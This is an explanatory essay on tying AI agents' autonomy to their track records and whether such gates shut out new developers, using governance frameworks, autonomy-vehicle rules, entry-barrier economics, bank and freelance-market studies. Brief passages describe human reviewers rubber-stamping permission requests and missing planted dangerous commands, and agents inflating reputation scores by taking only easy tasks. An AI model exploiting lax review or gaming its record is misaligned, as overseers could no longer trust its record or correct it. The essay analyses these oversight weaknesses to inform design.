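# Reputation-gated autonomy as a barrier to entry for new AI developers

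## How an AI agent's autonomy can be made to depend on its record

Reputation-gated autonomy lets an AI agent do more without human approval only after its stored record of past actions and their outcomes passes a threshold. Employers treat new staff in much the same way, starting them with small assignments and a probation period, and several designs published in 2026 apply this approach to AI agents. It is attractive because few firms would give an untried system control of their bank account. But a new developer, unlike one whose agents have worked for years, has no record and can get one only if somebody gives its agents work. A rule that keeps out unsafe agents may therefore also keep out new developers, however good their agents are.

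### Agents, autonomy and approval

AI agents have no generally accepted definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes them as usually planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a language model connected to other systems by tools, so that it can change a database entry or pay an invoice. The developer is the firm that trains the model, and the deployer is the firm that builds or runs an agent on it. Anthropic is both, because it trains the Claude models and runs the coding agent Claude Code on them.

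An agent's power, meaning what it can access, is separate from its autonomy, meaning how freely it acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision. It has very little power and a great deal of autonomy. An agent that has dozens of tools but stops to ask before each step has a great deal of power and very little autonomy.

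In practice, an agent's autonomy is defined by a list of actions that need a person's approval. IMDA distinguishes four arrangements. In the strictest, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making any payment. In the third, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as making a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, it needs no approval, but people may audit its actions afterwards. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

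Their central claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this into a procedure for organisations, which pick one of five "allowed" levels according to how much accountability they will accept. It predicts that most real applications will stay at the lower three. Gates depend on this separation because somebody has to be able to change what an agent may do without changing the agent itself.

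A customer, a platform, an insurer or a government may tie an agent's autonomy to its record. Customers already do this informally. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on usage data that Anthropic published, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The increase suggests growing trust, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been less cautious from the start.

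### One design step by step: the Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, put such a process into a formula. Their design, published in June 2026, tracks autonomy skill by skill, so that one agent might send routine reminders on its own while a person still checks every refund it prepares. Each skill sits in one of four states:

| State | What the agent may do | What the person does |
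|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe people at work; no outputs | Guides |
| L0 | Draft in a sandbox, with no outside effect | Reviews every output |
| L1 | Produce outputs meant for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2 | Carry out the skill alone, under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

Moving from Pre-L0 to L0 takes an observation period and a person's authorization. After that, promotion also needs evidence. The system groups outputs into windows of $N$ in a row and computes a correction rate for each window $W$:

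$$\rho(W) = \frac{\text{outputs in } W \text{ that needed a human correction}}{\text{all outputs in } W}$$

A skill goes up one level only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: $\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3})$.
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling: $\rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}$.
- Where the deployer has a validated automatic quality scorer, a set share of the outputs in the window reaches its pass mark.
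- A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records who did. The agent cannot promote itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window is 100 outputs and the ceiling on corrections is 5%. A reviewer corrects 12 outputs in the first window, then 9, then 6, then 3. The fourth window qualifies because its 3% correction rate is below both the first window's 12% and the ceiling, so a person may now sign off on the promotion. The first promotion therefore takes at least 400 reviewed outputs.

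The system demotes a skill automatically, without a signature, if the correction rate rises above a separate limit or the work drifts too far from what the agent has handled before. To regain its level, the skill must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorization. Other designs also make demotion easier than promotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows for minimum observation periods before promotion and for faster demotion. In *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, an agent can lose its level if a model upgrade makes the measurements worse.

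Taken literally, the first condition would hold back an agent that needed no corrections from its first day, because it could never need fewer. A sensible deployer would presumably waive the condition for such an agent. Still, the formula rewards improvement on the job, and a newcomer that starts with an excellent model has little room to improve.

Weber and Taneja themselves point out a more serious weakness, which is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. They recommend planting errors from time to time to find out which. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about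 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and testers may take less care than people whose own systems are at stake. Still, if reviewers miss dangerous steps nearly as often as the testers did, a clean record is weak evidence that an agent has behaved safely.

The promotion rule remains untested, and Weber and Taneja's pilot did not examine whether promoted skills go on to behave well. It measured answer quality, which rose from 0.717 to 0.957 on a scale up to 1 once the system had material on an expert's working methods. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model producing answers and another grading them.

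### Tying permissions to a reputation score

The Digital Apprentice operates inside one organisation, and the corrections it collects stay there. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) imagine a harder setting, a market where people and agents hand tasks to agents they have never dealt with. A delegator there has no corrections of its own and needs evidence from elsewhere.

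Their answer is reputation, which they define as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. They use "trust" to mean the private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task, so an agent with a high reputation may still fall below the threshold for a delicate task. Their definition of reputation combines two things worth separating, the stored record of the agent's history and the reputation proper, which is what others expect of the agent based on that record. A score often summarises these expectations.

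The system monitors the agent's work and records whether each finished task succeeded, what resources it used, whether the agent kept to deadlines and constraints, and how good the result was. The resulting score determines how much the agent may do, which Tomašev and colleagues call "graduated authority". Agents with low scores face caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight, while agents with high scores work with little interference. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent can hold a standing permission, so it need not ask each time. In high-stakes fields such as health care, an agent gets access for only one task at a time whatever its score, with a person's approval where appropriate. If an agent's score drops suddenly, the system immediately cancels its active permissions, including any it has passed on to other agents.

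In the essay *Earned, Not Configured*, the practitioner shyanming argues for a similar division, with policy setting the maximum autonomy for each type of action and the agent's record determining the actual level within that limit.

For a newcomer, the most important feature of the DeepMind proposal is that a reputation score above the threshold is only one of three ways for an agent to qualify for a standing permission. Membership of an organisation or a current safety certification also suffices, so a firm with no history could still get in, unless a platform adopted the score and dropped the alternatives. Tomašev and colleagues also see that agents could inflate a score by accepting only easy tasks, and they suggest signed credentials for particular skills as a remedy. They describe reputation as a valuable asset that gives its holder a reason to behave well, but it also gives the holder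 an advantage over anyone who lacks it.

### Licences, certificates and tests

A record is only one of the things that can open a gate, and the others treat newcomers quite differently.

California licenses self-driving cars in stages. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it may test one on public roads, even with a safety driver behind the wheel. The state's mileage requirements begin only at the next stage, so a company can apply for the first permit before its cars have driven any miles autonomously.

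Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" for AI agents. The developer gives an outside body a working agent and a written case that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body runs its own private evaluations and, if the case holds up, issues the certificate. A new tool or working environment can invalidate the certificate until the developer renews it.

IMDA advises organisations to test an agent before it does any real work, checking how accurately it carries out tasks, whether it follows policy and how it uses its tools, and then to release it gradually.

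A firm with no customers can, in principle, obtain all of these if it has money and a good product. A gate that depends on a record also requires real work over time, which laboratory preparation cannot supply.

Some systems check each action as it comes instead of relying on the agent's record. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default sent actions on its individual and team plans through a classifier, a program that blocks those it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check does not depend on how long the agent has been in service. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

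### Which gates exist

The clearest working example of making autonomy depend on a record is California's rules for autonomous vehicles, adopted on April 28, 2026. Manufacturers move from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then to commercial deployment. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each move requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, plus a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. A robotaxi company therefore needs 100,000 test miles before it can carry paying passengers without a driver. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the DMV can also revoke permits, for instance if it finds an unreasonable risk of injury. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing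 and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles.

There is little evidence of actual use in office software. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) is an open specification with four levels, from Intern to Principal. An agent must spend at least two weeks at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third, so reaching the top takes at least fourteen weeks. People must accept more than 95% of its recommendations at the second level, and it must have no critical incident at the third. It also needs security checks and sign-offs to advance. The Alliance describes one user, an unnamed healthcare IT team that took an agent from the first level to the second. The Digital Apprentice has had a small pilot. The scoring system in *Intelligent AI Delegation* and the autonomy certificates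 are proposals.

Payments are further along in practice, but no formal rule ties an agent's autonomy to its record. In September 2026, Mastercard launched an option that lets an agent buy things online without checking in before each purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cardholder decides how much the agent may spend, where it may spend it, and whether it needs approval. Meta's shopping agent leaves the final approval to the user. Demand for looser controls seems small so far. In a survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain, 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects demand to grow as people gain confidence through use, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).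 If he is right, consumers will decide how much autonomy to give an agent based on its past purchases, even without a formal rule.

### A payment gate with two developers

Suppose a payment network adopts a rule that lets agents make payments unsupervised after 30,000 supervised tasks without a serious failure. That record would give the network about 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than one task in 10,000. Two developers want their agents to qualify. The incumbent, which was in the market before the rule, handles 100,000 tasks a day, while the newcomer handles 200.

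$$\frac{30{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.3 \text{ days} \qquad\qquad \frac{30{,}000}{200} = 150 \text{ days}$$

The incumbent meets the requirement in about seven hours, while the newcomer needs five months, even though the same rule applies to both and we assume their agents are equally good. The gap widens if a serious failure resets the count to zero. If each fails on task 29,000, the incumbent can start again and finish the same day, but the newcomer loses 145 days of progress and needs another 150.

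Even the figure of 200 is generous. Throughout those five months, the newcomer's agent needs a person to supervise every payment, while the incumbent's does not. Customers may well switch to the incumbent, leaving the newcomer with fewer tasks a day and a longer wait. The example is also deliberately simplified. It credits every task to the developer, whichever agent or model version did the work, and assumes that supervisors notice every serious failure.

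### The entrenchment argument

In this example the newcomer arrives late, but it does arrive. The claim that reputation gates entrench incumbents is stronger, and it rests on these premises:

1. **The gate requires a record.** Without one, an agent may not act unsupervised, however capable and safe it is.
2. **A record comes only from being trusted with work.** Somebody has to give the agent real tasks, and customers have little reason to choose an untried agent when a proven one is on sale.
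3. **Incumbents already have a record**, or can build one in hours from the work they have.
4. **A record cannot be transferred.** A newcomer cannot buy one, borrow one or bring one along from another market.
5. **Gatekeepers accept nothing else in its place**, whether a certificate, a test result or money put up in advance.
6. **Therefore capable newcomers stay out**, or spend so long waiting that they run out of money or customers first.

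## When a required record counts as a barrier to entry

Economists disagree about which obstacles count as barriers to entry, and their definitions give different answers for the payment example. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace most of the disagreement to Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level for a long time without attracting new firms. In 1968, Stigler proposed a narrower definition, which includes only costs that a firm must pay to enter and that established firms do not pay.

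American courts have used both Bain's and Stigler's definitions of a barrier to entry. In 1984, in a case against AT&T, an appeals court followed Bain and treated the need for a large capital outlay as a barrier. Two years later, another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

### The same bill for both developers

Suppose that human review costs $2 a task in the payment example. Each developer needs 30,000 reviewed tasks, so each pays $60,000.

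| | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 100,000 | 200 |
| Cost of review to pass the gate | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Time to pass the gate | 0.3 days | 150 days |
| Tasks in the first year | 36,500,000 | 73,000 |
| Review cost per first-year task | $0.0016 | $0.82 |

The newcomer pays 500 times as much per task. Stigler would still see no barrier, because both firms pay the same bill and the difference comes entirely from their size. His answer would change if the rule exempted incumbents, or if the payment network accepted tasks that the incumbent had completed before the rule required anyone to review them. A network might well accept such old logs, and the incumbent would then pay nothing.

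The newcomer may have to cut its price to keep customers during its five months under supervision, which is another cost that might pass Stigler's test. The incumbent faced that problem for a few hours at most. Whether a price cut is a "cost of producing", as Stigler's definition requires, is debatable.

Under Bain's definition, whether a required record counts as a barrier depends on how long the disadvantage lasts. If the two firms' other costs are equal, the incumbent can charge almost 82 cents a task above cost before the newcomer could break even in its first year. Spread over five years at the same annual volume, the review bill comes to only 16 cents a task, and less if the newcomer grows. A 16-cent disadvantage probably keeps the newcomer out if customers pay 20 cents a task, but it hardly matters if they pay $5.

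Bain's test also requires incumbents to charge the higher price. The competition-law site Centro Competencia points out that a regulation could close a market completely while the many firms inside it kept prices competitive. Under Bain's definition, that market would have no barrier to entry. The same could happen if a required record kept out new AI developers while several large ones competed hard enough to keep prices low.

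Neither definition deals directly with the 150 days. McAfee and Mialon describe a separate "antitrust" barrier, which is a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than if the same entry had happened immediately at the same cost. They cite a 1985 case about carburetor repair, in which the Federal Trade Commission found no barrier of Stigler's kind but accepted that the public cares how soon new firms enter.

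The five-month wait clearly delays the newcomer, but society might not be better off without it, since the supervised tasks are supposed to reveal whether the agent is safe. A definition proposed by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1980 raises the same difficulty, because it adds to Stigler's test a requirement that the extra cost distort the use of resources from society's point of view. Under either definition, deciding whether a gate is a barrier requires knowing how much safety the wait adds.

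### Why customers may refuse a better newcomer

Customers can keep newcomers out even where no rule requires a record. *Moral Hazard as an Entry Barrier* (Farrell, 1986) showed how this can happen with experience goods, products whose quality buyers discover only after purchase. An AI agent's work is often an experience good. For example, a customer may not discover a mishandled payment until weeks later.

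Suppose a task costs $1.00 to do carefully and $0.40 to do carelessly. Incumbents do careful work and charge $1.50. A newcomer that can also do careful work offers it for $1.30.

At that price, the newcomer would earn 30 cents on a careful task and 90 cents on a careless one. If it intends to stay only a short time, careless work pays better. Customers can work this out, but they cannot see which kind of work they will get, so they expect the careless kind and keep paying $1.50. Even an honest newcomer with a better offer therefore loses the sale.

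Economists often expect the threat of entry to keep incumbents' prices down. If incumbents charge too much, another firm can enter, undercut them, and leave when prices fall. Farrell argues that a firm planning to leave so soon has the strongest reason to cheat its customers. Customers will therefore not buy from it, so the threat of entry may not restrain incumbents at all.

Farrell also found an advantage for whoever enters first. The first seller of a new service competes only with the customer's option of going without, so it can charge a good price, perhaps $2.00. Careful work then earns it $1.00 a task, which it would lose if customers caught it cheating. A later entrant has to offer customers a better deal than they already have, so it earns less from careful work but can still save 60 cents by being careless. It therefore has a stronger incentive to cheat, and customers have good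 reason to trust it less even if its owners are just as honest.

An introductory offer can sometimes overcome this distrust. According to Farrell, a firm's incentive to provide quality may depend on the scale at which it enters, and if so, an offer that brings in many customers at once may reassure them. Such an offer cannot reassure them under constant returns, which roughly means that doubling output doubles costs. It may still work for AI developers, because much of the work of making an agent safe, such as testing the model, costs about the same for a thousand customers as for ten. A developer with many customers therefore saves less per customer by skipping that work.

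A gate with a supervised period could also help with the problem that Farrell describes. If a person checks each payment before it goes out, the customer no longer has to trust that the newcomer has been careful, at least for mistakes that a reviewer can recognise on the spot. Once the agent has passed, the customer also has a public sign that it met the same standard as its rivals. The relevant comparison is therefore between a market with a formal gate and one in which each customer decides whom to distrust, and a newcomer might do badly in both.

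### What it costs to build a name

Farrell's customers worry about firms that cheat and disappear. A firm has a reason to stay honest if repeat business is profitable enough. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how profitable it has to be, assuming that a firm caught cheating loses all its future customers and cannot come back under a new name.

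Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, give a compact version of the calculation. Let $P$ be the price, $c_H$ the cost of careful work, $c_L$ the cost of careless work, and $r$ the interest rate over the time customers need to discover the quality. A firm that sells one task each period compares two plans:

$$\text{careful work forever: } \frac{P-c_H}{r} \qquad\qquad \text{cheat once, then no sales: } \frac{P-c_L}{1+r}$$

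The two are equal at the price

$$P^* = c_H + r\,(c_H - c_L)$$

If careful work costs $1.00, careless work costs 40 cents, and the interest rate is 10%, $P^*$ is $1.06. The 6 cents above the cost of careful work is the firm's reward for staying honest. At any lower price, a firm earns more by cheating, so customers who want careful work will not buy, even if the firm promises it.

A newcomer therefore cannot win these customers by charging less. Klein and Leffler expected new firms to compete by spending money they could not recover, for example on a logo or an expensive sign. This spending works like collateral, because a firm that cheats and loses its customers also loses the value of the sign. Firms would keep competing this way until the spending used up the profit from the extra 6 cents.

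Rasmusen and Perri dispute that last step. In Klein and Leffler's basic model, customers already know what careful work costs, so they learn nothing from a newcomer's expensive sign and have no reason to switch. The incumbents keep their profit although the law lets anyone enter. Rasmusen and Perri also describe an outcome in which the less efficient producers of quality serve the whole market, while more efficient firms stay out because customers expect bad work from them. Conspicuous spending helps when customers are unsure which firms can produce quality cheaply, because an efficient firm can afford spending that would ruin an inefficient firm that cheats.

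This is close to the entrenchment argument, except that customers' beliefs keep newcomers out instead of the gate. But the same model has other outcomes in which customers trust the efficient firms. Whether newcomers can enter depends on what customers believe, which cannot be determined from theory alone.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working paper for Shapiro (1983), gives newcomers a way in. They may sell from the first day, but only at the price of the lowest quality on the market, which in the example is 40 cents. If customers paid newcomers more than that, dishonest firms could enter, sell careless work for one period and leave with a profit. An honest newcomer therefore loses 60 cents on its first task. These are its dues. Afterwards it charges $1.06 and earns 6 cents each period, and at 10% interest that income is worth

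$$\frac{0.06}{0.10} = \$0.60$$

which exactly repays the loss. Shapiro concluded that a good reputation need not be a barrier to entry, since its owner earns only a normal return on what it cost to build. He added that it could become one in a market where the first firm finds a reputation easier to acquire. He also warned that profit figures can mislead. Anyone who leaves reputation out of a firm's assets will see 6 cents of apparently excess profit, which is the kind of evidence that Bain relied on.

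A newcomer's early losses rise when bad work is hard to detect, and Shapiro's example of something hard to detect is a safety feature. Suppose customers find out the quality of a task only one time in four. In his formula, 40% then replaces the 10% interest rate, so the extra charge for careful work rises from 6 cents to 24. The newcomer still loses 60 cents a period at the start, but for four periods on average instead of one. Serious failures by AI agents may be rare and hard to notice, so a developer whose main advantage is safety could wait a long time for customers to recognise it.

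A minimum standard can instead make entry easier. If every seller had to meet a standard that cost at least 70 cents a task, a seller who cheated could save only 30 cents. The extra charge would fall to 3 cents and the newcomer's initial loss to 30 cents. Customers who wanted the cheapest work would lose out, but a safety standard that applied equally to everyone could help a careful newcomer prove itself.

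### Why scarce finance makes the dues heavier

Shapiro's result that later income makes up for a newcomer's initial loss assumes that newcomers can raise money as cheaply as incumbents. Suppose investors regard the newcomer as risky and want a 20% return per period. An income of 6 cents a period is then worth only 30 cents to the newcomer, half of what it lost at the start. It would need 12 cents a period to break even, so incumbents could raise their price from $1.06 to almost $1.12 without attracting it. That is a barrier in Bain's sense. Whether it is one in Stigler's sense depends on whether the incumbents also had to pay 20% when they entered.

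Investors have reason to worry, because the money is gone if the attempt fails. McAfee and Mialon note that most firms can raise even large sums for a profitable entry, but that unrecoverable costs and uncertainty make each other worse. The payment gate combines the two. Consider an agent that is much safer than the gate demands, with one serious failure in 100,000 tasks. Its chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure is

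$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.74$$

If a failure resets the count, about one in four such developers has to start again at least once. After a late failure, the newcomer has to pay reviewers $400 a day for another five months.

A firm that can afford to train its own model can probably find the $60,000 in this example, and losing five months of sales is likely to hurt it more. If ten customers or platforms each required their own record, the firm would need 300,000 reviewed tasks, which would cost $600,000 and take more than four years at 200 a day.

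### New American banks after 2009

American banking offers a test of how much a longer probation period deters new firms, because a regulator lengthened one on a known date and later reversed the change. New banks go through a period of closer supervision, when they face higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations than older banks. In an August 2009 letter, the US deposit insurer, the FDIC (2009), extended this period from three years to seven and required new banks to get approval for any important change to their business plans during that time.

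The FDIC extended the period from three years to seven for safety reasons. Young banks made up a disproportionate share of those that failed in 2008 and 2009, and most of the young banks that failed did so in their fourth to seventh years. Under Stigler's definition, the four extra years would count as a barrier because established banks never had to serve them. New banks belonging to eligible existing holding companies were generally exempt, which gave established groups a further advantage.

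Bank openings then almost stopped. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, counted an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. The timing seems to point to the longer probation period, but the economy had also collapsed and interest rates had fallen almost to zero.

Low rates are especially hard on new banks, which have no older loans still earning higher interest. Adams and Gramlich used county data to estimate how bank openings depended on interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. Their model predicted that if regulation had had no new effect after the crisis, 34 banks would have opened in 2013, down from 136 in 2006. Weak economic conditions and low rates could explain this 75% fall on their own. Most other versions of the model put the fall between 61% and 86%.

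The effect of regulation was much harder to measure. The model's only measure of regulation was a variable that switched on in 2010, so it would also pick up anything else that changed around then, such as investors' fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich concluded that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0% to 93% of the decline. The two estimates can add up to more than 100% because many would-be founders may have had both reasons to stay out, in which case removing only one would not have changed their decision.

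The longer probation period does not appear to have been the main cause. Established banks also opened far fewer branches in new areas during those years, although the rule did not apply to them. The FDIC's letter covered only state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System, so founders could in principle have avoided it by choosing another charter, but openings nearly stopped under all charters at the same time.

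Low interest rates do not fully explain the fall in new bank openings either. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) followed openings through a period when rates rose again. The Federal Reserve's target range reached 5.25–5.50% in July 2023, yet only nine new banks opened that year. Openings averaged fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006.

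In Jones and colleagues' model, which uses national data since 1960, technology had the largest effect. Online banking lets an established bank serve customers far from its branches, so fewer places remain where a new bank would have the local market to itself. Large banks can also spread the cost of software over more customers. However, the model measures technology by IT investment across the whole economy, which has grown for decades, so the estimated effect could reflect some other long-term change.

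Regulation and the capital needed to open a bank also mattered, but relaxing both would do little to bring bank openings back to their earlier level. Jones and colleagues put the gain from a substantial easing at 13 extra banks a year in their results, but at five or six in their conclusion. At 2023 conditions, a typical reduction in opening capital added seven banks, while a typical reduction in the volume of federal regulation added four. The need for opening capital may therefore have deterred more founders than the overall volume of regulation.

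The FDIC went back to three years on April 6, 2016, the legal news site JD Supra reported. Combining the two studies' counts suggests that no more than about eleven banks a year opened from 2016 to 2024, though the studies count new banks slightly differently. That is more than in the previous six years but a small fraction of the earlier average. Openings should have recovered strongly if the longer period had been the main obstacle. Rising interest rates may account for part of even this small recovery.

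Deposit insurance limits what the banking case can show about AI agents. Depositors whose savings the government guarantees have little reason to distrust a new bank, so they probably showed little of the refusal that Farrell describes. Customers usually have no such guarantee when they let an unknown agent make payments, so they may avoid newcomers even where the official probation period is short.

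## The cold-start problem in credit and online marketplaces

People who lend money, hire freelancers or buy from strangers online usually have to judge the other party for themselves, and most look at its record. Beginners therefore face a cold-start problem, because they need a record to get the loans, jobs or sales that would build one. Economists have studied this problem in all three markets. In freelance work they have also run experiments, hiring beginners at random and applying for jobs through profiles they had created.

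### An empty credit file and a bad one

A lender can see missed payments in a bad credit file, but cannot tell whether an applicant with no credit record is careful or careless. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, also counts a group in between, adults who have a file but no score because the file contains too little information or no recent activity.

In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million American adults, or 11%, had no credit file in December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) lowered that figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8%. The original data had left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection, so the CFPB had counted them as having no file. Their files usually did not produce a credit score.

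By the latest count, in December 2020, the number of adults without a credit file had fallen to 7.0 million, or 2.7% of adults. Another 3.9% had a file too thin to score, and 5.9% had one that had gone stale. A small AI developer's record could also go stale if a gate counted only recent tasks, because the record would shrink whenever business was slow.

The payment gate in the earlier example is cruder than a credit file. Because a serious failure resets the count to zero, an agent that has just caused one and an agent that has never worked both need 30,000 clean tasks. Lenders have good reason to treat a borrower who has just defaulted differently from one with no credit history.

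### How a borrower's terms improve

In a 1989 paper, the economist Douglas Diamond modelled how borrowers acquire a reputation. Some borrowers in his model have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and some can choose between the two. Lenders cannot tell these groups apart and see only whether a borrower has defaulted before.

Leave out the borrowers who can choose for a moment, and suppose that half of all new borrowers are safe and always repay, while the other half repay 60% of the time. These numbers are invented. After $n$ loans repaid in full, the chance that a borrower repays the next one is

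$$p_n = \frac{1 + 0.6^{\,n+1}}{1 + 0.6^{\,n}}$$

A lender that only wants its money back on average charges an interest rate of $1/p_n - 1$:

| Loans repaid so far | Chance of repaying the next | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 25% |
| 1 | 85% | 18% |
| 2 | 89% | 12% |
| 3 | 93% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

The rate falls because risky borrowers default and drop out of the group with clean records, not because any borrower has become more careful. A safe borrower therefore pays 25% on its first loan only because it is grouped with risky ones. In this model, a default is much worse than having no record, because it reveals that the borrower is risky, and a lender would have to charge that borrower 67% to break even.

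Diamond's main result concerns borrowers who can choose between safe and risky projects. They are tempted to gamble because the lender bears much of the loss when a risky project fails. A good record can restrain them, since they would lose their cheap loans if they defaulted. But if the market starts out with many risky borrowers, new borrowers pay such high interest that their short records are not yet worth protecting, so they gamble. Reputation begins to improve behaviour only among those who have already repaid several loans.

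This lends some support to gates, because a developer with a long record has more to lose from misconduct than one that started last month. But Diamond's new borrowers can still borrow on the first day. Lenders charge them for the uncertainty, and real borrowers without a credit file can sometimes put down a deposit instead. The payment network in the example does not sell early access at a higher fee, so its newcomer has to wait even if it would pay more.

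### Who pays for the first job

A newcomer's first customer takes a risk and learns something useful to later customers. If the result is public, they learn it without taking that risk. Economists call such a benefit to outsiders an externality, and people usually do too little of whatever produces it.

Suppose one novice freelancer in four does work worth $13 a job, and the other three do work worth $1. Explaining the job and checking the result costs the employer $6. The average novice produces $4 of work, so the employer loses $2 even if the novice works for nothing. But a novice who turns out to be good will create $7 of value above the hiring cost in every later job. A one-in-four chance of finding such a worker is worth $1.75 per later job, so the first hire pays off for the market as a whole if a good worker can expect at least two more jobs.

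The first employer gets little of this gain, because a worker with a good public rating can ask for more money or go elsewhere. The novice would pay $2 for the chance, but freelance sites do not normally let workers pay their employers. As a result, employers don't hire novices and never find out which ones are good.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this idea by acting as the first employer that new workers lack. She advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers, and 3,767 people applied at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and used the other 2,815 as a comparison group. She gave everyone who did the job a public rating from one to five. Half of those hired could receive only a bland comment with the rating, while the other half could also receive details of their speed, accuracy and punctuality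 if they had done well enough.

Pallais's 2013 working paper reports that, among people who had never had a job on the site, 12% of the comparison group found work over the next two months, compared with 30% of those she had hired and given at most a bland comment. Their average earnings, excluding what she paid them, rose from $10 to $27. These figures probably understate the effect of a first job, because about 18% of the people she hired never did the work and so got no rating.

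A rating with a bland comment made no measurable difference to workers who already had jobs on their profiles, but detailed comments raised their average earnings from $101 to $187. The first piece of evidence about a worker seems to matter a lot, while later evidence has to be more informative to make a difference.

The timing suggests that the ratings mattered, rather than the experience or being hired. Other employers could see immediately that Pallais had hired someone, but they saw the rating only nine to eleven days later. Her workers were no more likely than the comparison group to find other jobs in the week when only the hiring was visible, but they were more likely to do so in the week after the ratings appeared. Among workers with high ratings, however, a comment revealing a missed deadline lowered earnings by about $35.

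Pallais also examined whether the workers she hired took jobs from others. Comparing oDesk's 74 job categories, she estimated that total work rose by about 950 hours a week, while the people she had hired worked about 1,010 extra hours. Little of their gain therefore came at other workers' expense. Under her most cautious assumptions, the benefits over six months exceeded the costs by more than $2,700, even though she had no use for the data they typed. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because the job categories her hiring affected most were not chosen at random.

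The same externality arises when a firm is the first to let an unknown agent handle its payments. It pays for the reviewers and suffers the early mistakes, while its competitors can wait for the results. The information may even be worth more than on oDesk, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a proven agent, while a good typist can work only so many hours a week.

Unlike the novices, an AI developer can address this problem by offering its agent for free and paying the $60,000 for the customer's reviewers.

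The other difference is that employers on oDesk had to post a public rating when a job ended, whereas a firm that corrects an agent's work in-house, as in the Digital Apprentice, has no reason to publish its corrections. Competitors then cannot benefit from the corrections, but the newcomer cannot show them to other customers either, so it has to prove itself again to each one.

Pallais found that ten hours of typing more than doubled a novice's chance of finding work, an encouraging sign that a little evidence can be enough. It was probably enough for later employers because they risked only a few dollars on the next job. A payment network cannot rule out a serious failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks from a single good job.

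### Whether a discount makes up for a missing record

Novices on oDesk could not pay to be hired, but they could ask for less money. Theorists disagree about whether a lower price helps newcomers. In Farrell's model, customers take a newcomer's low price as a warning of careless work, while in Shapiro's, they will buy from a newcomer if the price is low enough.

Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, tested this with real employers on a large freelancing site. They set up four profiles of data-entry workers in Pakistan, two with a good job history and two with none, and sent one application from each profile to each of 703 advertised jobs, for a total of 2,812 applications. Within each pair, they randomly chose which profile asked for the employer's full budget and which asked for 80% of it.

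| Applicant and price | Employer opened the application | Employer replied |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, full budget | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Experienced, 80% of budget | 10.5% | 6.1% |
| Novice, full budget | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Novice, 80% of budget | 9.4% | 5.3% |

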